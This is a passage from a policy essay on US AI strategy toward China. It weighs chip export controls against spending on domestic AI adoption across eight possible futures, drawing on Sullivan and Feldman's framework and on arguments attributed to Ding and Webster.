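A government cannot wait for these results before it chooses a policy. In an essay republished by Kritik Bakis, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who built AI systems for the government, propose a way to choose based on three questions. They ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or run into limits for a while, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Each question has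 two possible answers, which gives eight possible futures. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, also says that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on whether progress continues towards superintelligence, but Sullivan and Feldman show why answering that question alone is not enough.

They advise officials to test each policy against the future they think most likely. Officials should then check how the policy would do in the most dangerous futures, and whether they could reverse it if they were wrong.

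The essay has more on spreading American AI abroad than on adoption at home. The table's judgements on chip controls follow Sullivan and Feldman, and those on domestic adoption mostly come from applying Ding's reasoning to each future.

| Future | Chip controls | Spending on domestic adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Most valuable | Useful, but less urgent if agents do much of the work |
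| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Gain some time if China copies models, but nearly useless if it has good chips of its own | Important for turning shared breakthroughs into products |
| Limited progress, hard to copy | Slow China down, but can get in the way of sales to other countries | High priority |
| Limited progress, easy to copy | Little benefit, and possibly harmful | Highest priority, because everyone has similar models |

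China's aims affect how the controls would work. If its laboratories are racing, a shortage of chips slows the training of their next models. If Beijing cares more about adoption, the controls matter mainly when they leave businesses short of the computing power to run AI. These aims could change, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first.

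Chip controls are therefore partly insurance against a future in which superintelligence is possible and hard to copy. Someone who gives that future a one-in-five chance, and thinks the controls do some harm in every other future, should still want them if their benefit in that future is more than four times the harm in the others. At a one-in-fifty chance, the benefit would have to be more than 49 times the harm. Ding and Anthropic disagree largely about the chance of that future and the ratio of benefit to harm. The evidence from 2026 has raised the chance more than it has settled the ratio.

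Decisions about the controls are also only partly reversible. Washington can lift the controls quickly, but it cannot close the Chinese chip factories they encouraged. If it relaxes them, it cannot later recall the chips that China has bought. This favours controls that officials can adjust in small steps over a single large sale or a sudden total ban.

In August 2025 Webster recommended preparing for a long race while staying ready for a short one, because he thought artificial general intelligence was unlikely to arrive soon. He warned that if the United States gave up other long-term investments for a breakthrough that did not come, China could use the time to secure its lead in industry. The evidence for a short race is stronger now, but his warning still applies.

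Promoting domestic adoption does not require such a bet. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership's federal budget is comparatively small, and Congress can change it every year. The government will have wasted some of that money if AI agents soon do the work of the program's advisers. Otherwise, small factories will still need somebody to help them, even if the world's best model is American.
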